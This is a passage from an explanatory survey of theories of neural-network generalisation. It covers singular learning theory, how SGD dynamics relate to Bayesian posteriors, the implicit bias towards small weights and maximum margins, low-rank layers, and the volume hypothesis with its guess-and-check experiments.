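Basins can differ in shape as well as in scale. At a degenerate minimum, where the curvature is zero in some direction, the smaller the loss tolerance, the larger the low-loss region is relative to that of a non-degenerate minimum. For a single weight w, the loss w² is below 10⁻⁸ when w lies between −0.0001 and 0.0001, while the loss w⁴ is below 10⁻⁸ when w lies between −0.01 and 0.01, an interval 100 times longer. At a tolerance of 10⁻¹², the w⁴ interval is 1,000 times longer.

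The lengths scale as ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/4), where ε is the tolerance. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, generalises these exponents to any number of weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, state the rule for the neighbourhood of a single minimum. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum behaves, for small ε, like

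V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m, a positive whole number, is its multiplicity. An ordinary minimum with positive curvature in all K directions has λ = K/2. Degeneracy makes λ smaller, which means more volume. λ is also about the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small tolerance. Lau and colleagues point out that the classical version of the description-length argument assumes a quadratic minimum, which neural networks don't have.

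*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) gives the example of a small neural network with three weights, for which λ is 3/4 instead of the 3/2 that counting the weights would suggest.

The coefficient matters most for Bayesian learning, which keeps every weight setting and gives each a probability, called its posterior probability, according to how well it explains the data. With n examples and a log-likelihood loss, the posterior is proportional to exp(−nL(w)), times whatever prior one chose. This is the Boltzmann distribution at temperature 1/n. Settings within about 1/n of the minimum loss carry most of the weight, and their volume is about n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm of the total gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy:

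F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. Suppose region A has a loss 0.001 higher than region B, but a learning coefficient 100 lower. With 50,000 examples, A's higher loss adds 50 to its free energy relative to B's, and its lower coefficient subtracts about 1,080, so A is much more probable. B becomes more probable above about 1.4 million examples.

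For Bayesian learning, it is then a theorem that the expected error on new data exceeds the lowest error the model could achieve by about λ/n. *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (2024) states this result alongside the free-energy formula. The number of weights enters the result only through λ, which makes this the most precise form of the claim that large flat regions generalise.

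The theorem only describes what happens as n grows without bound, as *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes before deriving bounds for finite samples. It also requires a loss that is analytic (equal to a power series near every point), which ReLU networks don't have. Most importantly, its λ belongs to the expected risk, not the training loss. Wherever the zero-loss surface is smooth, with dimension K − N, and the loss curves upwards in the other N directions, the training loss has λ = N/2 whether the solution predicts well or badly. Volume can therefore distinguish good solutions from bad ones only through the constant c, or at special points where the surface crosses itself.

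Lau and colleagues estimated λ in real networks by running a noisy sampler close to the trained weights and measuring how much the average loss rose. When they trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though most of the runs had a training loss near zero. The theory predicts this pattern, though the evidence is a correlation across training settings.

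### How a Langevin particle finds the degenerate points

The Boltzmann distribution describes where noisy training settles in the long run, but not how it gets there. The two-weight network from the first section shows how this could happen. If we train f(x) = abx on the example x = 1 with target 0, the loss is a²b². The zero-loss solutions are the two axes, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. Near the a-axis, the loss is below ε when |b| < √ε/|a|, so the valley widens towards the origin.

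Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, analyses this kind of landscape. The slope along the a-axis is zero, but a particle's small sideways jitters produce an average pull of 1/|a| towards the origin. The pull grows without limit as the particle approaches the origin, which traps it. In general, Larsson finds the motion leads from less singular to more singular parts of the zero-loss set. He identifies a candidate for the limiting motion but does not prove that the process converges to it.

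A barrier between basins adds a waiting time. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, prove that the mean time to leave a zero-loss region over a pass of height h is proportional to

e^(h/T) · T^(λ − K/2) · (log 1/T)^(m−1)

At T = 0.001, lowering λ by 1 makes the stay about 1,000 times longer if the constant in front doesn't change. Both results assume noise of constant strength in all directions, and Wang and Zhu list extending them to real SGD noise as an open problem.

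### The measurements in Theory IIb

The previous section reported the flatness test in Theory IIb, which measures how far one can move the trained weights before the loss changes by 0.05. Zhang and colleagues also ran it on the top layer alone. The average distances were:

| Weights moved | Data | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | CIFAR-10 | 17.0 | 5.7 |
| All | MNIST | 45.4 | 6.9 |
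| Top layer only | CIFAR-10 | 19.5 | 12.1 |
| Top layer only | MNIST | 15.0 | 3.0 |

If the loss is roughly quadratic over these distances, the average curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Networks trained on random labels, which predict at chance, then sit in sharper regions than those trained on true labels, with average curvature about 9 times higher on CIFAR-10 and about 43 times higher on MNIST.

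But the Langevin argument is about competing minima on one loss surface, and changing the labels changes the surface. The test compares minima from two different surfaces, so it doesn't show that SGD settled in a flatter minimum when sharper solutions to the true labels were available, as the argument requires.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with extra Gaussian noise added to each SGD step. It behaved much like ordinary SGD, with slightly better validation accuracy. This only weakly supports their main claim, which they called a conjecture, because it shows that adding uniform noise does little harm, not that SGD's own noise is uniform.

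### Noise that fades

SGD's noise is far from uniform. For squared loss with one output per example, the gradient from example i is 2(fᵢ − yᵢ)∇fᵢ. It shrinks with the error on that example, so the noise weakens as the fit improves. At a zero-loss solution every batch gives a gradient of zero and SGD stops, whereas a Langevin particle would keep moving. Close to such a solution, the noise acts only along the N gradients ∇fᵢ, which are the directions in which the loss curves, and not along the flat directions. With cross-entropy, the loss never reaches zero, so the noise weakens but doesn't vanish.

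This invalidates the derivation of exp(−U/T). Huang and Deng explain that under such noise the distribution of the weights can settle while the weights keep circulating, which never happens in a Boltzmann distribution. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) treats each batch as a temporary change in the landscape instead of modelling the weights as a jostled particle.

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* shows that the prediction can fail badly. Its experiments use models with one or two weights that multiply the input by a polynomial q(w), so every gradient, noisy or not, contains the slope of q as a factor. In one dimension, SGD crossed a barrier from an ordinary minimum to a degenerate one, as the volume argument predicts. When both minima were degenerate, no run escaped from the less degenerate one, although the Bayesian posterior moved entirely to the more degenerate one. In two dimensions,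 SGD starting near a line of minima reached the most degenerate point if the loss was quadratic across the line. If the loss was flatter than that, the runs got stuck along the line, although there was no barrier.

Fading noise can still lead to flat places, by a different mechanism. Suppose each random update multiplies a weight by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance. The average factor is 1, but one update of each kind leaves 0.75 of the original weight, so the weight almost surely shrinks to zero eventually, and the noise vanishes there too. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) reports such an effect in trained networks, where SGD often ends in simpler subnetworks whose neurons have vanished or duplicate one another. Wu and co-authors (2024) proved that where a symmetry makes a direction flat, SGD's noise moves the weights along it to a single balanced point, whereas a Langevin particle would spread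 out along it.

Selection could also happen before the noise fades. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a small network on MNIST with SGD and switched to full-batch descent at various moments. Without noise, the network descended to the bottom of the valley it was already in. Later switches led to flatter valleys with lower test loss, up to a "freezing" time after which all the endpoints made similar mistakes. In most settings, freezing happened by the time the network reached perfect training accuracy. Larger steps and smaller batches delayed freezing and led to flatter endpoints.

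One possible explanation is that the noise is stronger where the curvature is higher, which gives a sharp valley a higher effective temperature than a flat one. If temperature is proportional to curvature, a valley with half the curvature of another has half its temperature. With equal barriers, if the barrier is three times the temperature of the sharp valley, it is six times that of the flat one. The exponential part of the escape time is then e³, about 20, for the sharp valley and e⁶, about 400, for the flat one. Uniform noise would give the same factor for both. This is a plausible replacement for the Boltzmann argument, but there is little evidence that it improves predictions, because test accuracy barely varied on the easy task studied.

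### Does SGD sample like a Bayesian posterior?

If SGD followed the Langevin equation, many independent runs would end up spread over the solutions in proportion to their posterior probability, perhaps at a different temperature. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this, including small steps and noise that can be treated as equal in all directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) argues that real networks violate these assumptions, and that SGD can get stuck along a degenerate direction where a Bayesian learner would not.

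Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, trained many identical networks on a toy problem, two interlocking crescents of points, and grouped the solutions into clusters. They compared the share of SGD runs in each cluster with the share from a Langevin-type sampler that approximates the posterior. The raw shares differed, with SGD runs ending disproportionately often in one cluster. They then corrected for how easily SGD can move through each region, which in their theory depends on the learning coefficient. After the correction, the two distributions almost coincided, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch that is zero for identical distributions) of 0.009.

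The numerical agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the correction contains an adjustable length scale that was chosen by checking how well the theory fitted the same SGD runs. The problem is also tiny, and the theory assumes that SGD reaches an approximate steady state.

Their own measurements on larger networks cast doubt on that last assumption. A freely diffusing particle travels a distance proportional to t^0.5 in time t. When a small language model, TinyStories-1M, was trained further, the distance its weights moved grew as t^0.33. For ResNet18, fine-tuned on small photographs, the exponent was 0.004, so training ten times longer moves the weights less than 1% further. Weights that move so little late in training are unlikely to have sampled different basins in proportion to their volume. Any resemblance to the posterior across basins would have to come from the early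 steps, when the noise was still strong, or from the starting point.

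## The view that gradient descent controls the size of the weights

Full-batch gradient descent has no noise to push it towards wide basins, yet it still ends at some zero-loss solutions and not others. Researchers call this tendency an implicit bias, because the training loss has no term that favours those solutions. The best-understood example is a bias towards small weights.

### One equation and two starting points

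Suppose a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has one training example, the input (1, 2) with answer 5. It fits whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, so the solutions form a line. The gradient of the squared error is 2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) times (1, 2), so every step moves the weights along (1, 2) and never along the perpendicular direction (2, −1), which is flat because moving along it doesn't change the error. From (0, 0), gradient descent reaches (1, 2), the point on the line closest to the origin. If it starts at (5, 0), which already fits, the gradient is zero and the weights don't move. In a linear model, gradient descent goes to the solution nearest its start, which is the smallest solution only if the start has no component along the flat directions.

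For the new input (1, 0), the smallest solution predicts 1 and the other predicts 5. The smallest solution always outputs zero for inputs perpendicular to the training inputs, here (2, −1), so it is right if the true rule does the same. If the true weights are (5, 0), the second input is irrelevant and the smallest solution is wrong. Its predictions also depend on the units of the inputs. Recording the second input in units ten times smaller changes the example to (1, 20), and the smallest solution then predicts about 0.01 for (1, 0) instead of 1. A bias towards small weights therefore helps only when the inputs are scaled so that the true rule has small weights too.

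### Classification and the maximum margin

Now suppose the same input (1, 2) belongs to class +1, and the loss is e^(−q), where q = w₁ + 2w₂ is the score. The loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing, but only their direction affects the sign of the score. Each step still moves the weights along (1, 2). If training starts from (5, 0), the component along (2, −1) stays fixed while the component along (1, 2) grows without limit, so the weights gradually turn towards (1, 2).

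The direction approaches (1, 2) very slowly, starting from 63° away. With small steps, the angle is still 45° when the step size times the number of steps reaches about 4,400, although the loss has by then fallen to 0.00005. To reduce the angle to 6°, that product must reach about 4 × 10⁴⁰.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general version. Their data are linearly separable, which means that some w gives every training example a score yₙ w·xₙ above zero, with labels yₙ of +1 or −1. The margin is the smallest of these scores divided by the length of w, or equivalently the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. For losses with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss, any starting point and a small enough fixed step size, the weights follow

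w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1, and for almost all datasets the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded. The weights therefore converge in direction to ŵ, the maximum-margin classifier, also known as the hard-margin support vector machine.

Gradient descent favours the maximum margin because the loss has an exponential tail. Each example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by e to the minus its score, so an example with score 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with score 20. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary matter. The weights become a positive combination of those examples, which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin classifier.

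The loss shrinks like 1/t, but the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/log t, so halving that error requires squaring the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence is why test accuracy can improve long after the training error reaches zero. The test loss can rise at the same time, because the loss on a misclassified test example grows with the weights.

Nacson, Lee and colleagues showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) that the result fails for losses with heavier tails. They also found that, for linear models with the exponential loss, taking larger and larger steps speeds up convergence to a rate of log(t)/√t.

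*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) links the bias towards large margins to prediction through standard theorems, which guarantee that classifiers with large margins generalise. This guarantee is useful only if the margin is large. When each input has more values than there are training examples, data with random labels are usually separable too, and gradient descent converges to their maximum-margin classifier, which predicts at chance. Gradient descent has the same bias with true and random labels, so the explanation has to rest on true labels allowing a larger margin.

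### Networks whose output scales with their weights

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to networks for which f(cw; x) = c^L f(w; x) for every positive c. ReLU networks have this property if they have no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input), and L is then the number of layers. Doubling all the weights of a three-layer network multiplies its output by 8. To compare networks fairly, Lyu and Li divide this scale out:

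normalised margin = minₙ yₙ f(w; xₙ) / ‖w‖^L

They assume that the training loss eventually becomes small enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. With the exponential loss, this is log(1/L(w)) / ‖w‖^L, where L(w) is the loss summed over the examples, and it approaches the true margin as the weights grow. The proof splits each movement of the weights into a part that lengthens them and a part that turns them. Any turning reduces the loss by more than lengthening alone would, and this extra reduction increases the margin.

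The theorem's result about the direction of the weights is weaker. Lyu and Li prove that any limit satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem of minimising ‖w‖² while keeping every score at least 1. Like a zero gradient in a problem without constraints, these conditions hold at the best solution but may also hold at other points. For a linear classifier, only the maximum-margin solution satisfies them.

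A network with four weights shows the difference. Let f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, with the single example (1, 2) in class +1. The KKT conditions hold if the network uses only its first path (a₁ = b₁, with a₂ = b₂ = 0), which gives a normalised margin of ½. They also hold if it uses only its second path, which gives a margin of 1, the maximum. The two solutions classify the input (1, −1) differently. If training starts with a₂ = b₂ = 0, these weights have zero gradient, so they stay at zero and the network uses only its first path.

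Starting close to the first path is nearly as bad. With a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂ = b₂ = 0.1, the margin rises throughout from 0.505, as the theorem requires, but is only 0.56 after a training time of one million. Reaching 0.75 would take a training time more than 120 digits long.

Lyu and Li measured the margin of a convolutional network trained on MNIST. After 10,000 epochs with a fixed learning rate, the normalised margin was about 0.00018. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, and the training loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Longer training also made the networks more robust to small changes in the images. This is good evidence that margins grow, but it does not show how much of the networks' test accuracy comes from that growth.

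### Other optimisers maximise other margins

The margin above uses the Euclidean length of the weights because the training algorithm is gradient descent. Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, maximises a margin based on the largest single weight. On the example (1, 2) it converges to the direction (1, 1). Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, tends to keep the sum of absolute values small and converges to (0, 1). Gradient descent's classifier assigns the input (3, −2) to class −1 and sign descent's assigns it to class +1, although both maximise a margin on the same data.

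Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, has been harder to classify. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a 2021 analysis of homogeneous networks found a bias towards the Euclidean margin. *Watch Your Step* (2026) describes a newer result by Gronich and Vardi, who found a bias towards the sign-descent margin instead, provided the learning rate shrinks faster than t^(1/L − 1), which is t^(−0.9) for a ten-layer network.

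The two results can both be true, because Adam's rescaling includes a small constant that prevents division by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than this constant, Adam behaves like ordinary gradient descent. The schedule also matters, according to *Watch Your Step*. A similar question arises for Muon, a newer optimiser that makes the update to each weight matrix close to orthogonal. Its idealised form maximises a margin based on the largest singular value of the weight matrix, and *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) studies when Muon loses this bias.

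### How Poggio's group changed its explanation

Poggio's group applied these ideas to deep networks in several steps, and withdrew some of its claims along the way. In *Theory of Deep Learning III*, Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues (January 2018) argued that because zero-loss minima are degenerate, the loss near one looks like a straight valley, as it does in a linear model. They called gradient descent in the two cases "topologically equivalent" and inferred that deep networks also converge to minimum-norm solutions from suitable starting points. They wrote that this "seems to explain away the generalization puzzle of today's deep networks".

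The analogy does not support that conclusion. Two flows are topologically equivalent if continuously stretching and bending the space can turn one into the other. Stretching preserves whether paths converge but not lengths, so the equivalence can't show that gradient descent finds the smallest solution. Gradient descent in a straight valley also only reaches a nearby solution. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, training that starts near (10, 0.1) ends near (10, 0.1), even though (1, 1) computes the same function with much smaller weights.

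The paper also moved away from the group's earlier emphasis on noise. It stated that full-batch descent could replace SGD on CIFAR without affecting the results, given enough computing time. That is hard to reconcile with Liao and Poggio's own runs, in which networks trained by full-batch descent predicted noticeably worse than those trained by SGD.

One experiment supported the picture of a flat valley. Poggio and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 until it had no training errors. They then added noise to each layer, with a quarter of the standard deviation of that layer's weights, trained for another 100 epochs, and repeated the procedure. The training loss recovered each time, but the weights grew and the test loss rose. A linear model would behave the same way, because gradient descent removes the noise across the valley and leaves the noise along it. The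 experiment suggests that larger weights are associated with worse predictions, but it also shows that gradient descent does not shrink weights that have become too large.

By June 2018 the group had restricted its claim to exponential-type losses such as cross-entropy. *Theory IIIb* (Poggio, Liao and colleagues, 2018) held that each layer converges to a minimum-norm solution under these losses, but not under the square loss. With the square loss, a linear model's solution depends on its starting point, as the start at (5, 0) showed, while with an exponential-type loss the direction of its weights eventually no longer depends on the starting point. The paper extended the linear result to deep networks with the Hartman-Grobman theorem, by which a nonlinear flow near certain equilibria is topologically equivalent to its linear approximation.

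That theorem doesn't apply when some directions have zero curvature, so they added a small weight decay term and let its strength go to zero. But the resulting equivalence is the same kind as before, which doesn't preserve lengths. The result is also explicitly local, since it describes the smallest weights for a specific minimum and does not establish which minimum training will reach.

### The hidden unit-norm constraint

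In its 2019 papers, the group dropped the analogy and calculated how the direction of each layer changes. *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* gives a short version of the calculation. *Theory III* (Banburski, Liao and colleagues, 2019) gives the full one, which replaced the paper's earlier versions. The group writes the weights of layer k as Wₖ = ρₖVₖ, where ρₖ is the length of Wₖ and Vₖ is its direction, with length 1. In a ReLU network without biases, the lengths multiply into a single factor ρ, so f(W; x) = ρ f(V; x), and the classification depends only on the directions.

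Let Gₖ be the negative gradient for layer k. Ordinary gradient descent, with very small steps, changes Wₖ at the rate Gₖ. By the chain rule, the length and direction then change at the rates

dρₖ/dt = Vₖ·Gₖ
dVₖ/dt = (1/ρₖ) Sₖ Gₖ

where Sₖ removes the part of Gₖ that points along Vₖ. Now suppose one imposes the constraint that every Vₖ has length 1 and trains the lengths and directions separately. This is equivalent to weight normalisation, an existing training technique. The equation for the length stays the same, and the one for the direction becomes

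dVₖ/dt = ρₖ Sₖ Gₖ

The two direction equations differ only by a factor of ρₖ². Both rates are zero when SₖGₖ = 0, so the two methods have the same critical points. The group concluded that ordinary gradient descent contains a hidden unit-norm constraint. The match occurs only for the Euclidean norm. However, the two methods converge at very different speeds. For a linear classifier with one support vector, the error in the direction shrinks like 1/log t under ordinary gradient descent and like t^(−½ log t) under weight normalisation.

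Calling this a constraint overstates it, because any non-zero set of weights has a direction of length 1, including the weights of a network trained on random labels. The exponential-type loss has the more important effect by making ρ grow without limit, so that the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient.

Two methods with the same critical points can also reach different ones in training. In the four-weight network above, the two single-path solutions are critical points of both methods, and one has twice the margin of the other. The factor ρₖ² changes how fast the directions turn relative to how fast the weights grow, so two runs from the same start can follow different paths and, in a network with many critical points, stop at different ones. The review itself states that the result holds "if the dynamics converges".

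Banburski and colleagues write that their mechanism accounts for generalisation as the number of examples grows and the network stays fixed, but does not explain the common case of far fewer examples than weights. They also leave open what would ensure convergence to the "best" of the maximum-margin solutions. In *Explicit regularization and implicit bias in deep network classifiers* (2021), the group analysed the square loss with batch normalisation and weight decay as basic assumptions, so the control over the size of the weights was now partly explicit.

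### Dividing each layer by its norm

If only the directions of the weights matter, networks should be compared after removing the weights' lengths. Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018), in *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, did this with networks that had the same architecture and no training errors but different test errors. Some networks trained for 30 epochs on data with partly shuffled labels, then for 80 epochs on the true labels. Others started from larger random weights. More shuffling and larger starting weights both led to worse test performance.

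For the unnormalised networks, the training loss showed no clear relation to the test loss. The researchers divided each layer's weights by their Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), which leaves a ReLU network's classifications unchanged. When plotted against each other, the normalised training and test losses fell close to a straight line. The table shows fits for three-layer networks, with 154,464 weights on CIFAR-10 and 165,784 on MNIST. I calculated the last column from the slope, as explained below the table.

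| Networks compared | Slope | Intercept | R² | Intercept if the line passes through ln 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, different amounts of label shuffling | 0.836 | 0.377 | 0.9998 | 0.378 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training only | 0.812 | 0.433 | 0.966 | 0.434 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training and random labels | 0.964 | 0.084 | 0.9999 | 0.082 |
| MNIST, different starting weights | 1.008 | −0.017 | 1.0000 | −0.017 |

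Liao and colleagues took the small gap between training and test loss as a sign that classical generalisation bounds are tight for normalised networks. But these networks have very small outputs. On MNIST, the score of the most likely class averaged only 0.027 after normalisation, compared with about 60.6 before. A ten-class network whose scores are all zero has a cross-entropy of ln 10 (about 2.303) on any data. All the normalised losses are close to this value, as the paper notes, so training and test loss can't be far apart. A line through the point where both losses equal ln 10 has an intercept of (1 − slope) × ln 10, which almost exactly matches the fits, so the intercept is not separate evidence of good generalisation.

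The random-label networks show this, because they have zero training error and chance-level test error, yet their normalised training and test losses are nearly equal. The fit in the third row is also a weak test, because the points form two groups and a line can always pass through two points.

The experiment still shows that a measure based on the size of the weights can distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels, which the VC dimension cannot do. When the scores are small, the loss is approximately ln 10 minus the average lead of the correct class's score over the mean score. The normalised training loss therefore measures how confidently a network classifies its training data relative to the size of its weights. It ranked networks trained on true labels well by test performance, even though it uses no test data. For random labels it was close to ln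 10, so those networks needed large weights to achieve small leads.

The experiment also relied on networks with different starting points reaching different test errors. This conflicts with the claim in *Theory IIIb* that the limit does not depend on initial conditions, unless the networks were at different minima or still very far from the limit.

### Weight decay and low-rank layers

Another proposal concerns the rank of the weight matrices, the number of independent directions in a layer's output. A low-rank layer is simpler than its number of weights suggests. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022) showed in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* how SGD with weight decay can produce such layers.

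In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a matrix of rank at most 1, so a batch of B examples gives an update of rank at most B. Weight decay multiplies the old weights by 1 − 2ηλ at each step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. After n steps, the weights consist of updates with total rank at most nB plus a remnant of the old weights, which shrinks exponentially with n. If the length of the weight matrix settles down, the matrix (scaled to length 1) ends up within ε of one with rank at most

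B log(2/ε) / (2ηλ)

The formula predicts lower rank for smaller batches, larger steps and stronger weight decay. Galanti and colleagues observed all three effects when they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The bound is loose, though. They compared it with a network whose layers were 10,000 units wide, using B = 6, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.008. For ε = 0.1 it limits the rank to about 11,200, but the rank of a layer that wide can't exceed 10,000.

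Low rank does not seem to be the main reason networks generalise. Galanti and colleagues found that it had only a marginal effect on test accuracy. Their theory also requires weight decay, but the small Inception network in the random-label experiment predicted well without it.

Later work has strengthened the theory without removing that requirement. *Towards Better Generalization* (2024) proves a tighter bound on the rank without assuming convergence. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) trained regression networks with four strengths of weight decay, including zero. The layers' weights lined up with their features only at the strongest setting, 0.001, which also gave the low-rank weights.

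### A case where every norm grows

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a case where gradient descent makes the solution larger instead of smaller. The task is to fill in the unknown entry x of a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0). The three known entries are the training data, and x stands for a new prediction. The model is a linear network (a product of two or more matrices), trained from a small random start to minimise the squared error. An earlier conjecture held that such training finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). Here that solution is x = 0.

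Every exact solution has determinant x·0 − 1·1 = −1. For the starting points Razin and Cohen analyse, the determinant of the product never changes sign during training, and it is positive at the start with probability one half. When it starts positive, the network can approach an exact fit to the data but never reach it. For the determinant to stay positive, x times z, the entry that should be zero, must exceed the product of the other two entries, which is close to 1, so x must grow roughly like 1/z. By the time the loss is 0.00005, x is at least 98. As the loss goes to zero, x goes to infinity, and so does every norm of the matrix.

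Meanwhile, the matrix approaches one with rows (x, 1) and (1, 1/x), which has rank 1. Here a lower rank requires a larger norm, and gradient descent moves towards the lower rank. Razin and Cohen suggest that rank may describe the implicit bias better than norm does. They found a similar tendency towards low rank in experiments with tensor factorisation, which corresponds to a type of nonlinear network.

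The example is extreme. If the zero entry is a small number ε instead, x stops at a finite value of about 1/ε, and the effect weakens as ε grows. The example also concerns the norm of the function the network computes, under the squared loss, so it doesn't contradict the theorems about the norm of the weights in classification. But it shows that no single norm of the solution can describe the bias of every network. *Watch Your Step* cites a 2021 impossibility result by Vardi and Shamir for ReLU networks trained with the squared loss. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes from such results that norms may not be enough to explain implicit regularisation, though rank minimisation remains a possible explanation.

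## The view that most networks that fit the data generalise

If networks generalised mainly because of one optimiser's bias, changing the optimiser should greatly affect how well they generalise. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained the same image network on CIFAR-10 with thirteen methods, eleven of them gradient-based. All thirteen trained networks did far better on test images than a linear model with 298,369 weights, which also fitted every training image but got only 49% of the test images right. Huang and colleagues concluded that networks generalise largely because of the geometry of the loss rather than the optimiser.

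Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, turned this idea into the volume hypothesis. On this view, the architecture ensures that, among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that predict well fill far more space than those that predict badly, so almost any method that reaches zero loss will probably end at a good one. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) states the hypothesis in its most testable form, that networks would still generalise if we replaced gradient descent with guess-and-check, which draws random weight settings until one fits the data.

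Some researchers use the same name for a slightly different claim. Pakman and colleagues point out that *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) is about the volume of individual basins with low training loss. A large basin may be easy to find, but its size doesn't show what share of all the weight settings that fit the data also generalise.

### Poisoned minima

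Huang and colleagues wanted to compare minima that generalise well with minima that generalise badly, but ordinary training rarely produces bad ones. They made some by adding a second term to the loss that is low only when the network misclassifies a set of extra examples from the same source as the training data. Minimising both terms gives a network that fits the training set but misclassifies nearly everything else.

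SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, provided 531,000 spare images to use as poison. A standard ResNet-18 reached 97.1% test accuracy, while one trained with the poison reached 28.2%. Both classified every training image correctly and had the same architecture, starting weights and other settings. In a smaller problem, two interleaved spirals of points, poisoned training runs started from points along SGD's path each found a bad minimum nearby. SGD ended at 98.5% test accuracy, whereas the bad minima scored below 53%, near chance for two classes.

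They then measured each basin by moving from its minimum in 3,000 random directions until the loss reached 0.1, and recording the distance r. In n dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ. The good basins on SVHN had at least 10^10,000 times the volume of the bad ones. In a network with 269,722 weights, the size of their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, a basin needs to be only 9% wider in every direction to have that much more volume.

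This figure has two problems as evidence for the volume hypothesis. The average of rⁿ depends almost entirely on the few widest directions, which a sample of 3,000 will usually miss, so the estimate is rough even on a logarithmic scale. More seriously, the experiment compares individual basins but doesn't count them. There are about 10^500,000 ways to label all 531,000 spare images wrongly. Even if the network can produce only a tiny fraction of them, bad basins could outnumber good ones by more than 10^10,000 to one. The measurement is better evidence that a given bad minimum is hard to hit than that bad minima are rare in total.

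### The guess-and-check experiments

Guess-and-check avoids the counting problem by sampling from the whole set of weights that fit the data. Chiang and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, on 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. For each guess, they drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and they kept the networks that classified all the training images correctly. Bad solutions existed, since the same network could fit the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images.

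The training sets had to be very small. If each of a network's answers were a fair coin flip, it would fit 32 two-class examples about once in 4.3 billion draws, and each further example would double the expected number of draws.

The networks found this way had about the same test accuracy as SGD-trained networks with similar training loss. Cross-entropy depends partly on the size of the weights, so Chiang and colleagues divided each layer by its norm, as Liao and colleagues had done, then grouped networks by normalised loss and compared them within each group. In slides on the work, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better without the grouping, because most guess-and-check networks have a higher normalised loss than SGD-trained networks.

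That concedes a lot, because the hypothesis is about the typical network that fits the data, and SGD's networks had unusually low loss for their size. Within the groups, lower loss also meant better predictions. The experiment therefore shows that random networks that fit the data predict far better than a pessimist would expect, but it leaves a role for SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, later traced even the agreement within groups to a poor choice of starting weights for SGD.

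For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used two other gradient-free methods. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random changes around the best network so far. Both produced networks that generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. The researchers noted that this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis. Both methods improve a network step by step, so they could have biases of their own.

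### Simple functions get more of the weight space

The leading explanation for the large volume of good solutions starts from the fact that many weight settings compute the same function. Suppose the two weights in the network f(x) = abx are each −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance. Of the nine combinations, five compute the zero function, two compute x and two compute −x, so choosing the weights uniformly at random does not choose the function uniformly at random. Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, traces simplicity bias in general to this difference between building a network at random and picking a function at random, and argues that the optimiser is not the driving force behind it.

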